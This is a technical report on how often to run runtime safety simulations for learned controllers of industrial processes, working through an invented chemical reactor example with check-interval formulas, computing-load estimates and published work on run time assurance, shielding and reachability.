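# How often to run safety simulations on an AI-controlled process, and when a good record justifies running fewer

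## What runtime safety simulations are and why operators want fewer of them

A runtime safety simulation runs a computer model of an industrial process while the real process operates, to check whether the controller's actions could lead to a dangerous state. This report covers learned controllers, which are control programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do at 110 °C, but that rarely works with a trained neural network. Engineers therefore test the network's actions, and a simulation lets them do so without risking the equipment.

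These simulations use computing capacity, and they seem less necessary for a controller that has run for months without trouble. One proposal is therefore to run them often at first and less often as failure-free operating time builds up. Little has been published on this exact practice. Most of the relevant reasoning comes from control theory, reliability statistics and industrial inspection, and applying it here requires care.

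An invented chemical reactor illustrates the problem. Its contents normally sit at 95 °C and must not go above 120 °C. In the worst case, the reaction heats them by 1 °C per minute. Emergency cooling takes 10 minutes to stop a rise, and a full simulation of the reactor takes 1 minute. The example is plausible. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a learned controller for a simulated polymerisation reactor. The controller earns reward for bringing temperature and concentration closer to their targets, and receives a penalty of 1,000 points for a thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the cooling can remove the heat.

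### Controller, checker and fallback

The reactor's control system runs in a loop. Sensors measure temperatures and flows, and the learned controller uses these readings to choose an action, such as a new setting for the coolant valve. A checker between the controller and the valve lets the action through or blocks it. When an action fails the check, a fallback controller can take over. The fallback can be a simple, trusted controller or a shutdown action, and in this reactor it is the emergency cooling. The reactor responds, and the loop repeats with new readings.

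Engineers have several names for this arrangement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls it run time assurance and describes its parts as a primary controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The paper opens with an F-16 that was diving over Arizona in May 2016 after its student pilot passed out in a hard turn. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a human, but this made no difference because the monitor doesn't need to know how the primary controller works. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) uses an older name, Simplex, and tests the same three parts with neural networks controlling a pendulum and a small rover.

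*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways the checker can intervene. Switching transfers the whole process to the fallback controller. Shielding rejects or alters a single action and leaves the learned controller in control. A plant can use both, with shielding for small local violations and switching when the process nears a safety boundary or the assumptions behind the check no longer hold.

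The monitor's importance depends on what else protects the plant. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) considers two cases for AI-controlled equipment, such as a chemical plant. In the first, the plant already has a safety function that works independently of the control system. The AI can then misbehave without making the plant unsafe, though it may cause unnecessary shutdowns, which is a reliability problem. In the second, there is no such function, and the monitor and the old control logic must keep the plant safe together. The operator must then show that the monitor detects trouble and transfers control before the plant enters an unsafe state, that the old logic can avoid that state once it has control, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. An operator who wants to run fewer checks should know which case applies, because a missed fault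 probably reduces production in the first but may cause an accident in the second.

The safe envelope is the set of process states that count as safe; for the reactor, those at or below 120 °C. A checker that only tests whether the process is inside its envelope right now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it satisfies the constraint, but no braking can save it. They therefore define a safe set, a part of the permitted states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller:

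x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Here x is the state, t₀ the starting time and C_S the safe set. The definition depends on the controller, since better brakes would make the set larger. A reactor at 119 °C and still heating is much like the car, because the emergency cooling acts too slowly. The checker has to predict future states, and simulation is one way to do that.

### What goes into a safety simulation and what comes out

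The simulation takes as input the present state of the process, the action under test, a model of how the process responds, and an assumption about disturbances, such as the worst-case heating rate. It calculates the path the temperature would take over the coming minutes if the action went ahead. In a careful design, it then calculates a second path, on which the fallback controller takes over after the action, to check whether the controller could still keep the process safe.

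A patent application that the European Patent Office published in 2023, *Digital Twin-Based Process Control in an IoT Network*, describes the basic step. A computer in a network receives control commands meant for a technical system and sends them, with a validation request, to a digital simulation of that system, often called a digital twin. The simulation executes the commands to establish whether the system can carry them out in accordance with the request. Keeping a digital twin supplied with live data is a separate task. A patent that the same office granted in 2024, *Method and System for the Closed-Loop Control of a Chemical Process*, covers this task for industrial-scale chemical plants. Sensor data flow to a separate computer, which repeatedly recalculates the state of the process. The patent uses this data path for control, but a safety simulation would need the same one.

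When a proposed action fails its simulation, the system can try again with a different one. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design for running computing centres in which an optimiser proposes where to place work and a digital twin tests every proposal for power balance, thermal margins, delay and regulatory compliance. If a proposal fails, the optimiser receives a tighter constraint that rules it out, then makes a new proposal. This keeps untested proposals from reaching the equipment but adds delay to each control cycle.

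A physical process does not pause for a second attempt. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of such checkers, points out that the checker cannot halt the environment and must decide immediately whether to let the action run or replace it with a safe one. The reactor is slow enough that there might be time for one retry, but an engine is too fast.

A passed simulation is also only as reliable as the model it runs on. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several rules for switching to a safe controller, including one based on simulation and one that computes every state the system could reach. Safety violations were rare overall, but some occurred under both of these rules. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for laboratories run by AI systems, calls for detailed simulation where a reaction could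 run away, and for models that need less computation where less is at stake. It also calls for comparing each prediction with what then happened, which continually tests the model. An operator who simulates less often makes fewer of these comparisons, so it can take longer to notice that the model no longer matches the real plant.

### A learned controller on a real engine

The clearest working example of the loop comes from an engine test bench at RWTH Aachen University, although its checker runs no simulations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a controller directly on a single-cylinder research engine in which the fuel mixture ignites by itself under compression. This kind of combustion is efficient but hard to control, and one bad input can severely damage the engine. Once per combustion cycle, the controller received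 eight values, including the heat released and the steepest pressure rise of the previous cycle, and set a valve timing and the injection times for gasoline and ethanol.

Nobody knew in advance what limits the checker should enforce, so before the training a measurement program moved the engine's settings outward from a safe starting point, step by step and in many directions, and recorded where the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. This took 68,000 combustion cycles. During training, the checker looked up the measured directions closest to the controller's proposed action and averaged their limits, giving more weight to closer directions and to limits that the program had tested often, then added a small tolerance. If the action went beyond the resulting limit, the checker moved it back towards the starting point until it lay on the limit, and the controller received a penalty.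 Calculation, data transfer and checking together had to fit into 13 milliseconds, so Bedei and colleagues chose a method that needs little computing.

The published snapshots cover one load and one class of engine states. The share of the controller's chosen actions that lay outside the limits was 88.5% after 2,000 cycles, 53.2% after 12,500 and 12.9% after 27,000. The controller did learn to stay within the limits more often, but early in training the checker was replacing nearly nine actions in ten, and a log of engine damage alone would have shown none of this. Anyone who keeps a record of failure-free hours under a checker should also count the checker's interventions.

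### Guard checks and audit simulations

The checks on the engine and in the computing-centre design are guard checks, which must pass before the action or the next stretch of control may proceed. A Siemens patent application, which Prosecution Insights reproduces under the title *Control Device for Controlling a Technical System*, describes another. Its safety module checks whether a learned controller's signal would push an operating parameter past its limit and, if so, converts the signal into an admissible one. A full simulation of the invented reactor takes a minute, so a guard check there would more naturally cover a stretch of control than each small valve movement.

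An audit simulation, by contrast, is a larger simulation that engineers run to find hidden faults in the controller while a separate guard protects the process. *EAST* (2026) shows what one can look like for robots. Its test program runs a learned robot controller in a digital twin and deliberately introduces faults, such as moving an object from its expected place, corrupting the controller's observations, or altering an action before it reaches the simulated robot. The tests don't move a real robot or delay any real actions.

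Schneider Electric has patented something similar for industrial plants (*Adding AI to process safety*, Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025). According to *AI-Powered Safety*, a trade press account, two AI agents work in a replica of the plant. One changes conditions such as pressure to provoke failures, and the other tests protective measures such as alarms and shutdowns.

The risk of running fewer simulations depends on which of the two kinds is reduced, so a plan to do so can't be judged until that is specified. If the operator skips a guard check, the controller's next actions reach the process unchecked, and harm can follow within minutes. How long the process can safely run without a check depends on its physics. If the operator skips an audit, the guard still protects the process, but a latent fault, one that is present but has not yet shown itself, can stay in the controller longer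 and has more time to be triggered. That risk is real but slower to develop.

### The proposal to check less often

The check interval is the time from the start of one check to the start of the next. The failure-free record is the operating time in which operators observed no dangerous failure, under stated rules for what counts as one. A decreasing schedule makes checks less frequent as that record grows. Under such a schedule, the reactor's operators would run simulations at short intervals in the first weeks after the learned controller takes over, then at longer ones if nothing goes wrong.

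Operators want to run fewer simulations because of the computing load, and they cite the controller's good record to argue that they safely can. Simulations occupy processors that the operator has to buy or could use for something else, and Nesti and colleagues warn that some forms of look-ahead analysis are too heavy for real-time systems altogether. When a controller has behaved well for a long time, operators trust it more, and the next check seems less likely to find anything. That trust alone would not be a reason to stop checking, since a check that seldom finds anything would still be worth running if it used no resources.

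Few patents or papers study this proposal by itself, and none appears to set out such a schedule for simulations explicitly. The trust motive does appear in writing about human supervision. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that good performance raises trust and so permits lighter oversight, while abnormal situations and new contexts call for more. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". Both sources concern people's attention rather than simulations, and neither specifies how much good performance is enough or how fast oversight should shrink.

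The engine test bench comes closest to a real case. After the first round of training, Bedei and colleagues wanted the controller to run the engine with half its energy from ethanol. The measurement program had never explored that region, so the checker had no limits to apply there, and they switched the checker off. They made the controller change its behaviour slowly and reduced the random variation in its actions. In three test runs over the next 120,000 cycles, violations of the pressure limit fell from 159 to 64 to 4. Bedei and colleagues write that this was feasible "only because a safe policy was learned before".

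This is the trust argument in practice, and it worked on one research engine, but it only weakly supports a decreasing schedule. Checking went from every action to none in a single step, and no rule about the length of the record determined when that happened. The checker was also switched off just as the controller entered unfamiliar conditions, which is when *Human-controllable AI* calls for more oversight.

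Other designers would not give the record this role. *GURU* (2026) describes a plan, with no results yet, for a very small nuclear reactor with a learned controller and a digital twin that runs faster than real time. When the live reactor strays from the region in which engineers have certified the model, the prediction error rises. The learned controller then automatically loses its authority, and the system steers the core towards a safe shutdown state. The controller's authority depends on how well prediction and measurement agree at that moment, regardless of how long the reactor has run without trouble. *GURU* also rejects a learned controller's average accuracy as a basis for safety, arguing that nobody can reliably quantify the probability of a systematic software fault. An operating record is a different kind of evidence from average accuracy, but the same objection applies to a schedule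 that reduces simulations over time, because such a schedule relies on some estimate of how likely the controller is to fail.

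## What each check costs in computing, and cheaper ways to run it

Operators should work out how large the computing load is before accepting any extra risk to reduce it. The calculation is simple, and at some plants there will be little to save.

### Calculating the load

A check usually covers several scenarios, each a set of assumptions about what might go wrong, such as a partly blocked coolant line or an unusually reactive batch of feedstock. The load is then

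load = c × H × S × n

where c is the processor time needed to simulate one minute of operation, H is the look-ahead in minutes, S is the number of scenarios per check and n is the number of checks per hour.

Suppose that the reactor model needs 2 seconds on one processor core to simulate one minute, and that each run looks 30 minutes ahead. One run takes 60 seconds. The operator wants 20 scenarios and runs them side by side on 20 cores, so the full simulation still takes 1 minute. With a check every 10 minutes, the load is

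2 s × 30 × 20 × 6 = 7,200 core-seconds per hour

The checks keep two cores busy on average. Checking once an hour would reduce this to a third of a core.

A modern server processor has dozens of cores, so this operator would save very little. A model that tracks flow and temperature at thousands of points inside the vessel might need a thousand times as much processor time, so the saving could be larger.

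### What published systems measured

Most published timings come from vehicles and robots, which need an answer within a fraction of a second. A reactor operator can't use these timings to predict how much computing a check will take, but they do show how much this depends on the method.

Some checks need little computing at run time because engineers do most of the work in advance. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a shield whose safety rules engineers prove beforehand with a theorem prover. At run time the shield only evaluates a formula and updates its estimates of unknown quantities, such as the slope of a railway track. As the estimates improve, it can permit more actions. In four simulated tasks, shielding took between 2.5% and 14.3% of training time. The percentage would be different in operation because a finished controller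 no longer spends time learning, so the time per step is a better guide. The proofs also take engineering time. Of the 32 proofs, 5 needed real effort, though an experienced user could complete them in under an hour.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, leave more of the checking until run time. A neural certificate is a neural network that assigns a number to every state. If those numbers meet certain conditions, the system can never leave its safe set. Checking the conditions for every possible state is slow. For one eight-layer network, a standard tool had not finished after two hours. Henzinger and colleagues instead check only the states the system could reach within a short look-ahead.

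In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) calculate every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force an accident, whatever the controller did. Engineers used to do this calculation once, before operation, and it took minutes to hours. Weekly and Bayen repeat it during operation on a graphics processor.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to a safety simulation. Its filter runs a full physics model of a four-legged robot to check whether the planned footsteps would lead to a collision and, if so, searches for safer ones.

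| Source | Task and hardware | Time per check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Simulated trains, robot and aircraft; Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 | 0.38–2.44 ms | No fixed limit (training) |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Simulated satellite rendezvous | Under 16 ms on average | 100 ms |
| Weekly and Bayen | Pursuit problem with four state variables; Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada | 16 ms on a coarse grid, 222 ms on a finer one | 33 ms, for 30 updates per second |
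| Shirwatkar and colleagues | Four-legged robot; Nvidia RTX 3090 | About 110–800 ms for the search, depending on its settings | 333 ms, for 3 plans per second |

Weekly and Bayen's method covers every state on its grid, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their coarse grid has 31 points per variable, which gives just under a million cells for four variables. At that resolution, a reactor model with ten variables would need about 800 trillion cells. Simulating selected scenarios is more realistic for a process of that size, although it leaves other scenarios unchecked.

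One way to get the measurement wrong is to time only the safety calculation. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a check on a robot took 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available, but the safety calculation took only 11.4. Finding the objects in the camera image and measuring their distance took 28. A reactor's operator should likewise count the time needed to collect sensor readings and estimate the reactor's present state.

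A check that is too slow for real use can also perform well in simulation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares a simple filter, which took 43 milliseconds per step, with one that stays closer to the controller's own action, which took about 220. The slower filter exceeded the 50-millisecond limit but still performed well because the simulation paused until it finished. A real robot's surroundings would keep changing in that time.

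The time a check takes also depends on the hardware. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports 1.59 milliseconds for a cruise-control filter but cautions that the figure applies only to the computer used. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts arithmetic operations per control step, which makes methods easier to compare across machines. An operator still has to time the check on the plant's own computer.

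### Average load and reserved capacity

Checking the reactor hourly instead of every 10 minutes reduces the average load by five-sixths, but the operator can't cut the hardware by the same fraction because each check still needs 20 cores for a minute to deliver its result on time. A decreasing schedule also needs a reset rule that returns it to frequent checks after a specified event, such as a failed check. The full rate must be available immediately after a reset.

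The operator could keep fewer cores and accept slower checks. Two cores can run all 20 scenarios every 10 minutes, but each result would arrive 10 minutes after the readings it was based on. Even this minimum is six times the average load under hourly checks.

Audit simulations, by contrast, can wait in a queue for hours because a separate guard protects the process in the meantime. The capacity they need is therefore much closer to their average load, so running fewer of them may let the operator buy less hardware.

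The saving from running fewer guard checks depends on how the idle cores are used. On a computer that serves only the reactor, idle cores save a little electricity. On shared hardware, they can run other jobs if those jobs stop immediately when a check needs the cores. A company with many reactors could also share one set of 20 cores among them. Since each check takes a minute, the set could serve 60 reactors with staggered hourly checks. But if all 60 used the same learned controller and engineers found a fault in it, every schedule would reset to the full rate at once, just when the checks mattered most, and the shared cores could serve only ten reactors at that rate.

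Leaving computers idle is more useful when they run on a battery. Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023), in *SEO*, note that the computers in a self-driving car can cut its range by up to 12%. Their energy-saving framework estimates how long the car could keep its current steering and speed before becoming unsafe. During that time, the framework can switch off two object detectors or send their work to a nearby server. In simulated drives with the safety filter active, switching the detectors off saved 43.8% of their energy on an empty road and 22.6% with four obstacles. Sending their work to the server saved up to 89.9%, though this counts only the energy used in the car, not by the server.

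The work by Odema and colleagues is weak support for running fewer safety checks, because they save computation only on detectors that the safety filter does not use. Everything the filter depends on keeps running at full capacity.

### Making each check cheaper

An operator can also keep the interval and reduce the work in each check. This often lowers the reserved capacity as well as the average load, whereas thinning can lower only the average load. Reducing the work usually makes each check less accurate or narrows its coverage, and the operator has to weigh that against the possible harm, just as with a longer interval.

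One option is to train a neural network to approximate the slow calculation. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, did this for a safety filter on a simulated car. The original filter solves two optimisation problems at every step. The first finds the smallest unavoidable violation of the car's limits over the next 50 steps, and the second finds the acceptable action closest to the one proposed. The network learned from 10.9 million examples to estimate the answer to the first problem. On an AMD Ryzen 7 5800X processor, the average solve time fell from 176.5 to 3.04 milliseconds, a 58-fold reduction. The times also varied much less, which reduces the spare computing capacity needed to cover slow cases.

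Approximating the original filter with a network weakens its guarantee. A car that starts outside its limits converges to the safe set under the original filter, but with the network it converges only to a region around that set, and only if the network's error is small enough. When the error was large, the car did not return within its limits. The fastest version also can't guarantee that an acceptable action will exist at every step. A version that does took 4.57 milliseconds, still 39 times faster than the original. On a real plant, engineers would probably have to retrain the network whenever the equipment changed.

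It is safer to let the network propose actions and then to check them exactly. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) train a network to propose a whole sequence of actions, then run the sequence through the process model. If it breaks a limit, or performs clearly worse than a stored sequence that already passed, the controller uses the stored one. Proposing and checking took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds on one core of an AMD EPYC 9654, compared with averages of 12 to 35 milliseconds for full optimisation. The networks broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of test runs without the check and in none with it.

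That result assumes that the model matches the real system, and these tests used the same model to stand in for the real system. It also helps only where most of the computing goes into searching for a good action. The reactor's check simulates an action that the controller has already proposed, so there is no search to replace. Didier and colleagues' approach is closer to what the reactor needs, though its guarantee is weaker.

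Running fewer scenarios is simpler. If the operator draws scenarios at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of failures in the sample is likely to be from the true share:

r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2S)

Here r is the margin of error, S the number of scenarios and δ the accepted chance that the margin is too small. Clement and colleagues use this formula to estimate how often their controller accepts the network's proposals, and they needed 3,000 test runs for a margin of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Applied to the reactor, the formula gives a margin of 30 points for 20 scenarios and 61 points for 5. It is cautious, and tighter formulas exist for the case where every scenario passes, but 20 random scenarios are still too few to rule out a rare danger. Engineers can learn more from a few scenarios by choosing the worst cases they can think of, but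 the check then depends on whether they thought of the right ones.

A shorter look-ahead also reduces the work, though sometimes less than proportionally. For one faulty certificate, cutting the look-ahead of Henzinger and colleagues' monitor from 20 seconds to 4 reduced the average computing time per step by a little more than half, from about 6.9 to 3.1 milliseconds. The number of test runs with warnings fell from 181 to 5, out of 323. Some of the lost warnings may have concerned states that the satellite would never have reached, and a monitor that runs ten times a second gets many more chances to catch the rest. A reactor checked hourly doesn't get those chances. Cutting its look-ahead from 30 minutes to 10 would reduce the load by two-thirds, but the check would miss a dangerous temperature rise. In the worst case, a reactor at 95 °C would reach only 105 °C in 10 minutes, so the simulation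 would pass, although the temperature would reach 120 °C after 25 minutes.

Finally, a smaller check can determine whether the full one needs to run. Shirwatkar and colleagues first simulate only the planned footsteps. If this predicts no collision, the robot carries on. Otherwise the filter starts its search, which simulates 512 alternatives in each of three rounds. The reactor's operator could simulate the scenario that seems most dangerous and run the other 19 only if the predicted temperature rose above, say, 110 °C. Most checks would then use a twentieth of the computing, but a danger that appeared only in one of the other 19 would go unnoticed. The operator would also have to reserve almost as much capacity as before, since the remaining scenarios must be able to start immediately. And because they start only after the first run has finished, a full check would take two minutes instead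 of one, and the reactor could heat up by another degree in the extra minute.

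## How long the process itself can safely go between checks

Hourly guard checks would save computing but would not protect the reactor. From 95 °C, it could reach its limit in 25 minutes, 35 minutes before the next check. The physics of a process determines the longest safe interval between guard checks, and the operator has to calculate that interval before considering any saving.

### The ceiling for the reactor

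Suppose that nothing except a failed simulation starts the emergency cooling. The worst moment for the learned controller to go wrong is just after a check has taken its readings. The wait for the next check, the simulation and the emergency cooling must then all fit into the time before the reactor reaches its limit:

longest interval = time to reach the limit − simulation time − fallback time

At 95 °C this gives 25 − 1 − 10 = 14 minutes. The reactor would be at 109 °C when the next check started and 110 °C when the result arrived, and cooling would stop the rise at 120 °C. At 105 °C the longest interval is 15 − 1 − 10 = 4 minutes. From 109 °C upward, no interval is permissible. Cooling that starts between 109 and 110 °C can still keep the reactor within the limit, but there is no time to wait for another simulation, so a reading in that range should trigger cooling immediately.

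The operator can therefore check every 10 minutes only while the readings stay at or below 99 °C. If they never exceed 95 °C, the operator can extend the interval to 14 minutes, which reduces the load by 29%.

The formula also limits how few cores the operator can use. With two cores, the simulation takes 10 minutes, which lowers the maximum interval between checks at 95 °C to 5 minutes, so one check would not finish before the next was due. Four cores would be enough at that temperature, because the simulation would take 5 minutes and the interval could be up to 10.

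Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, gives a general version of this calculation. Engineers specify the permitted states and the fastest rate at which the system can move towards their edge. They use these to work out how long the last safety calculation remains valid, then subtract the time needed to renew it. If a system has several limits, the shortest time applies. For example, if the reactor's pressure could reach its limit in 18 minutes, the ceiling would be 7 minutes, even though the temperature alone would allow 14.

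One of the delays is easy to leave out, as Malik's main example shows. A car must stay at least 3.0 metres behind another. The gap can close at 8.5 metres per second, the car checks it every 0.30 seconds, and a new radio message takes 0.10 seconds to arrive. Malik sets the threshold for requesting a message at 5.55 metres, which covers the 0.30 seconds but not the 0.10. A car just above the threshold at one check could be just over 3.0 metres away at the next, and would move another 0.85 metres closer before the message arrived. Covering both delays requires a threshold of 6.4 metres. Malik's simulation had no violations, but it did not test this worst case.

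The reactor's 14 minutes also depend on every number in the formula. If the thermometer can read 2 °C too low, the longest safe gap between checks falls to 12 minutes. If the reaction can heat the contents by 1.5 °C per minute, the gap falls to less than 6 minutes, even if the cooling still needs only 10. Reactions usually speed up as they get hotter, so engineers need to use the fastest rate between the present temperature and the limit.

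Fourteen minutes also leaves no reserve. The designers of the F-16's automatic recovery system measured their reserve as "time available", which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots in a 1995 study dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached their comfort threshold. The designers used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. They wanted the system to act late, because pilots might switch off one that interrupted them unnecessarily. On a reactor, the main drawback of intervening early is lost production, so the operator can keep a larger reserve.

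The ceiling on the time between checks is usually stricter than it needs to be. In Malik's 100-second car simulation, a schedule based on the fastest possible closing speed sent 248 messages. A schedule that kept measuring the actual gap sent only 15, because the gap was usually stable. Neither let the gap get too small, but the second schedule works only if the measurements continue between messages.

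### Why a good record does not raise the ceiling

The formula uses the distance to the limit, the heating rate, the simulation time and the fallback time, but not the probability that the controller will go wrong. A failure-free year may be evidence that a wrong action is unlikely, but if one occurs, the reactor still reaches 120 °C in 25 minutes.

Malik proves that no safe schedule can wait longer than the calculated time, because a longer wait could let the system leave its permitted states. The framework also assumes that each renewal works regardless of what happened before, so it cannot settle whether a good record justifies a longer wait, and the physical argument is stronger on that question.

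It may be reasonable for an operator to accept a longer interval if the probability of failure is small enough. With checks every 30 minutes, a simulation may still catch a slow fault, but protection against the fastest one depends on the controller not failing. The operator then has to show that the failure rate is low enough, and can no longer cite the check as a guarantee.

A good record is also weak evidence for lowering the assumed worst-case heating rate of 1 °C per minute, even if the reactor has never heated by more than 0.4 °C per minute. A well-behaved controller keeps the reactor away from the conditions in which it heats fastest, so the record contains little evidence about them. Laboratory tests of the reaction would be better evidence, and a lower proven rate would raise the ceiling on the interval. Physical changes would also raise it. Cooling that works in 5 minutes would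 add 5 minutes to the interval, while even an instantaneous simulation would add only one.

### Calculating every state the process could reach

For the reactor, subtraction is enough because one temperature and one heating rate describe the danger. In a real vessel, temperature, pressure and concentrations affect one another, so engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates every state the process could enter within a given time. The calculation covers all disturbances within stated bounds and, if the engineers choose, every action that any controller could take. The exact set of states can rarely be calculated, so the software usually calculates a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the larger set is safe, the real process is too, but the extra states can cause false alarms.

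*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses reachability to set an interval much like the reactor's. Its method protects a control computer from hackers by restarting it with clean software. After each restart, the computer calculates when the next one must happen, assuming that an attacker will have full control until then. The plant must stay within its limits until the next restart is complete. A simple safety controller must then be able to keep the plant within those limits while bringing it to a state where the controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The time needed to restart corresponds to the reactor's simulation time, and the recovery time corresponds to its cooling time.

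If the plant is too close to a limit, no restart time meets these conditions, and the safety controller keeps running the plant until it has moved it far enough away. Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system, and expect restarts to cause little disruption where temperatures change slowly. The comparison with a learned controller is imperfect, because a restart removes the attacker but passing a check doesn't remove a hidden fault.

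A runtime assurance system can use the same calculation to choose when to switch to the fallback. In Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, the monitor runs once every Δ seconds and switches if

Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe

Here, s is the present state, the asterisk stands for any controller, and φ_safe is the safe set. The monitor therefore switches if any sequence of actions could take the robot out of the safe set within two check periods. One period covers the wait for the next check, and the other covers the safe controller's delay, since it also runs periodically and may take up to Δ to act.

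The guarantee requires a safe controller that can keep the robot in φ_safe from anywhere inside it. For the reactor, "at or below 120 °C" does not meet this requirement because cooling is slow. If 110 °C is the highest temperature at which the fallback can take over, the rule gives 2Δ = 15 minutes at 95 °C, or a check every 7.5 minutes. This is stricter than the 14-minute ceiling because the rule allows for a second period, which emergency cooling does not need since it can start as soon as a check fails.

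Desai and colleagues need to know only which actions the learned controller can output. But a passed simulation then does not lengthen the interval between checks, because the controller may choose different actions a minute later. Engineers could justify a longer interval by making the controller follow the simulated sequence of actions until the next check, but it could then no longer respond to new readings.

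A longer check period also makes the fallback take over earlier. The rule would switch the reactor to emergency cooling above 100 °C with Δ at 5 minutes, but above 95 °C with Δ at 7.5 minutes. Since 95 °C is the normal operating temperature, any rise would then interrupt production. The lost production could easily cost more than the computing saved by checking less often.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested reachability with learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They set the look-ahead to 1.0 second, based on how long the car took to stop, and allowed 25 milliseconds for each calculation. The car had 93 collisions in 1,440 simulated runs. Of these, 53 occurred at the highest speed with controllers trained to imitate another driver, and a longer look-ahead prevented them in later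 runs. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, though the only obstacles on its track were the walls.

The reachability calculation was mathematically sound, but it did not guarantee that the whole system was safe, because Musau and colleagues had not proved that their fallback controller was safe and the calculation assumed that the car would hold its current steering and throttle for the full second. The monitor could therefore switch to the fallback controller too late for the car to avoid a collision.

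### Switching rules that act too late

A common rule is to simulate the learned controller for a fixed time and switch to the fallback only if the simulation enters an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* shows with a three-state example that this rule can fail. The fallback would keep the system in its starting state, but the learned controller moves it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A one-step simulation allows the move because the middle state is not itself unsafe, but by the next check neither controller can prevent the violation.

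The same thing can happen in the reactor because its cooling acts slowly. Suppose the reactor is at 112 °C and the check looks 5 minutes ahead. The simulation predicts at most 117 °C, and the check passes. But even if the cooling started immediately, the temperature could reach 122 °C before it stopped rising.

A longer look-ahead works for the reactor because engineers know how long the cooling takes. With checks every 14 minutes, a look-ahead of 25 minutes covers the time between checks, the time to run the simulation and the cooling time, provided the simulation assumes the worst action the controller could take. This approach does not solve the problem in general, because the path from the middle state to the unsafe one could be longer than whatever look-ahead is chosen.

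The general solution is to switch to the fallback before the process leaves its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) explicitly requires that the fallback can handle every state in which the system might call it. When a simulation checks this, the simulated path under the fallback should therefore end in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as a cooled reactor with a steady temperature.

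Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe, but it can be unnecessarily cautious. A second counterexample differs only in the middle state, where the learned controller would return the system to the start, while the fallback would still cause a violation. The rule never lets the learned controller enter the middle state, although using that controller throughout would have been safe. The recoverable set is also hard to calculate for complex systems. In most experiments, the researchers used the ordinary safe set for the reachability and simulation rules, which is why both rules could permit violations.

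*Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan) describes a monitor that calculates whether any sequence of control actions could still keep the plant safe over the look-ahead, whatever the disturbances. It raises an alarm when no controller can guarantee safety any longer. If there is no alarm, a suitable sequence exists, but the plant's fallback may not be able to produce it, so an operator should not use this monitor to set the interval between guard checks.

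### A safety filter that allows for its own computing time

A recent safety filter shows in detail how to allow for a slow calculation. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, start with a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. An action is acceptable if h does not fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

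The function α shrinks to zero as h does, so the system must slow down as it approaches the edge. For the reactor, h could be 120 minus the temperature in °C. With α(h) = 0.05h per minute, the contents could heat by up to 1.25 °C per minute at 95 °C, by up to 0.5 °C per minute at 110 °C and not at all at 120 °C. This function would protect the reactor only if the controller could slow the heating immediately. Since emergency cooling takes 10 minutes, engineers would need a function that allows for the delay.

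The filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the one the controller proposes. The calculation takes up to T seconds, and the new action takes effect exactly T seconds after the calculation begins. Until then the old action continues and the system keeps moving, so the old action must remain acceptable throughout the delay and the new one must suit the state at the end of it. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) handles a known delay by running the inputs already under way through a model and calculating the new action for the predicted state. A reactor check could likewise start its simulation from the state predicted for one minute later.

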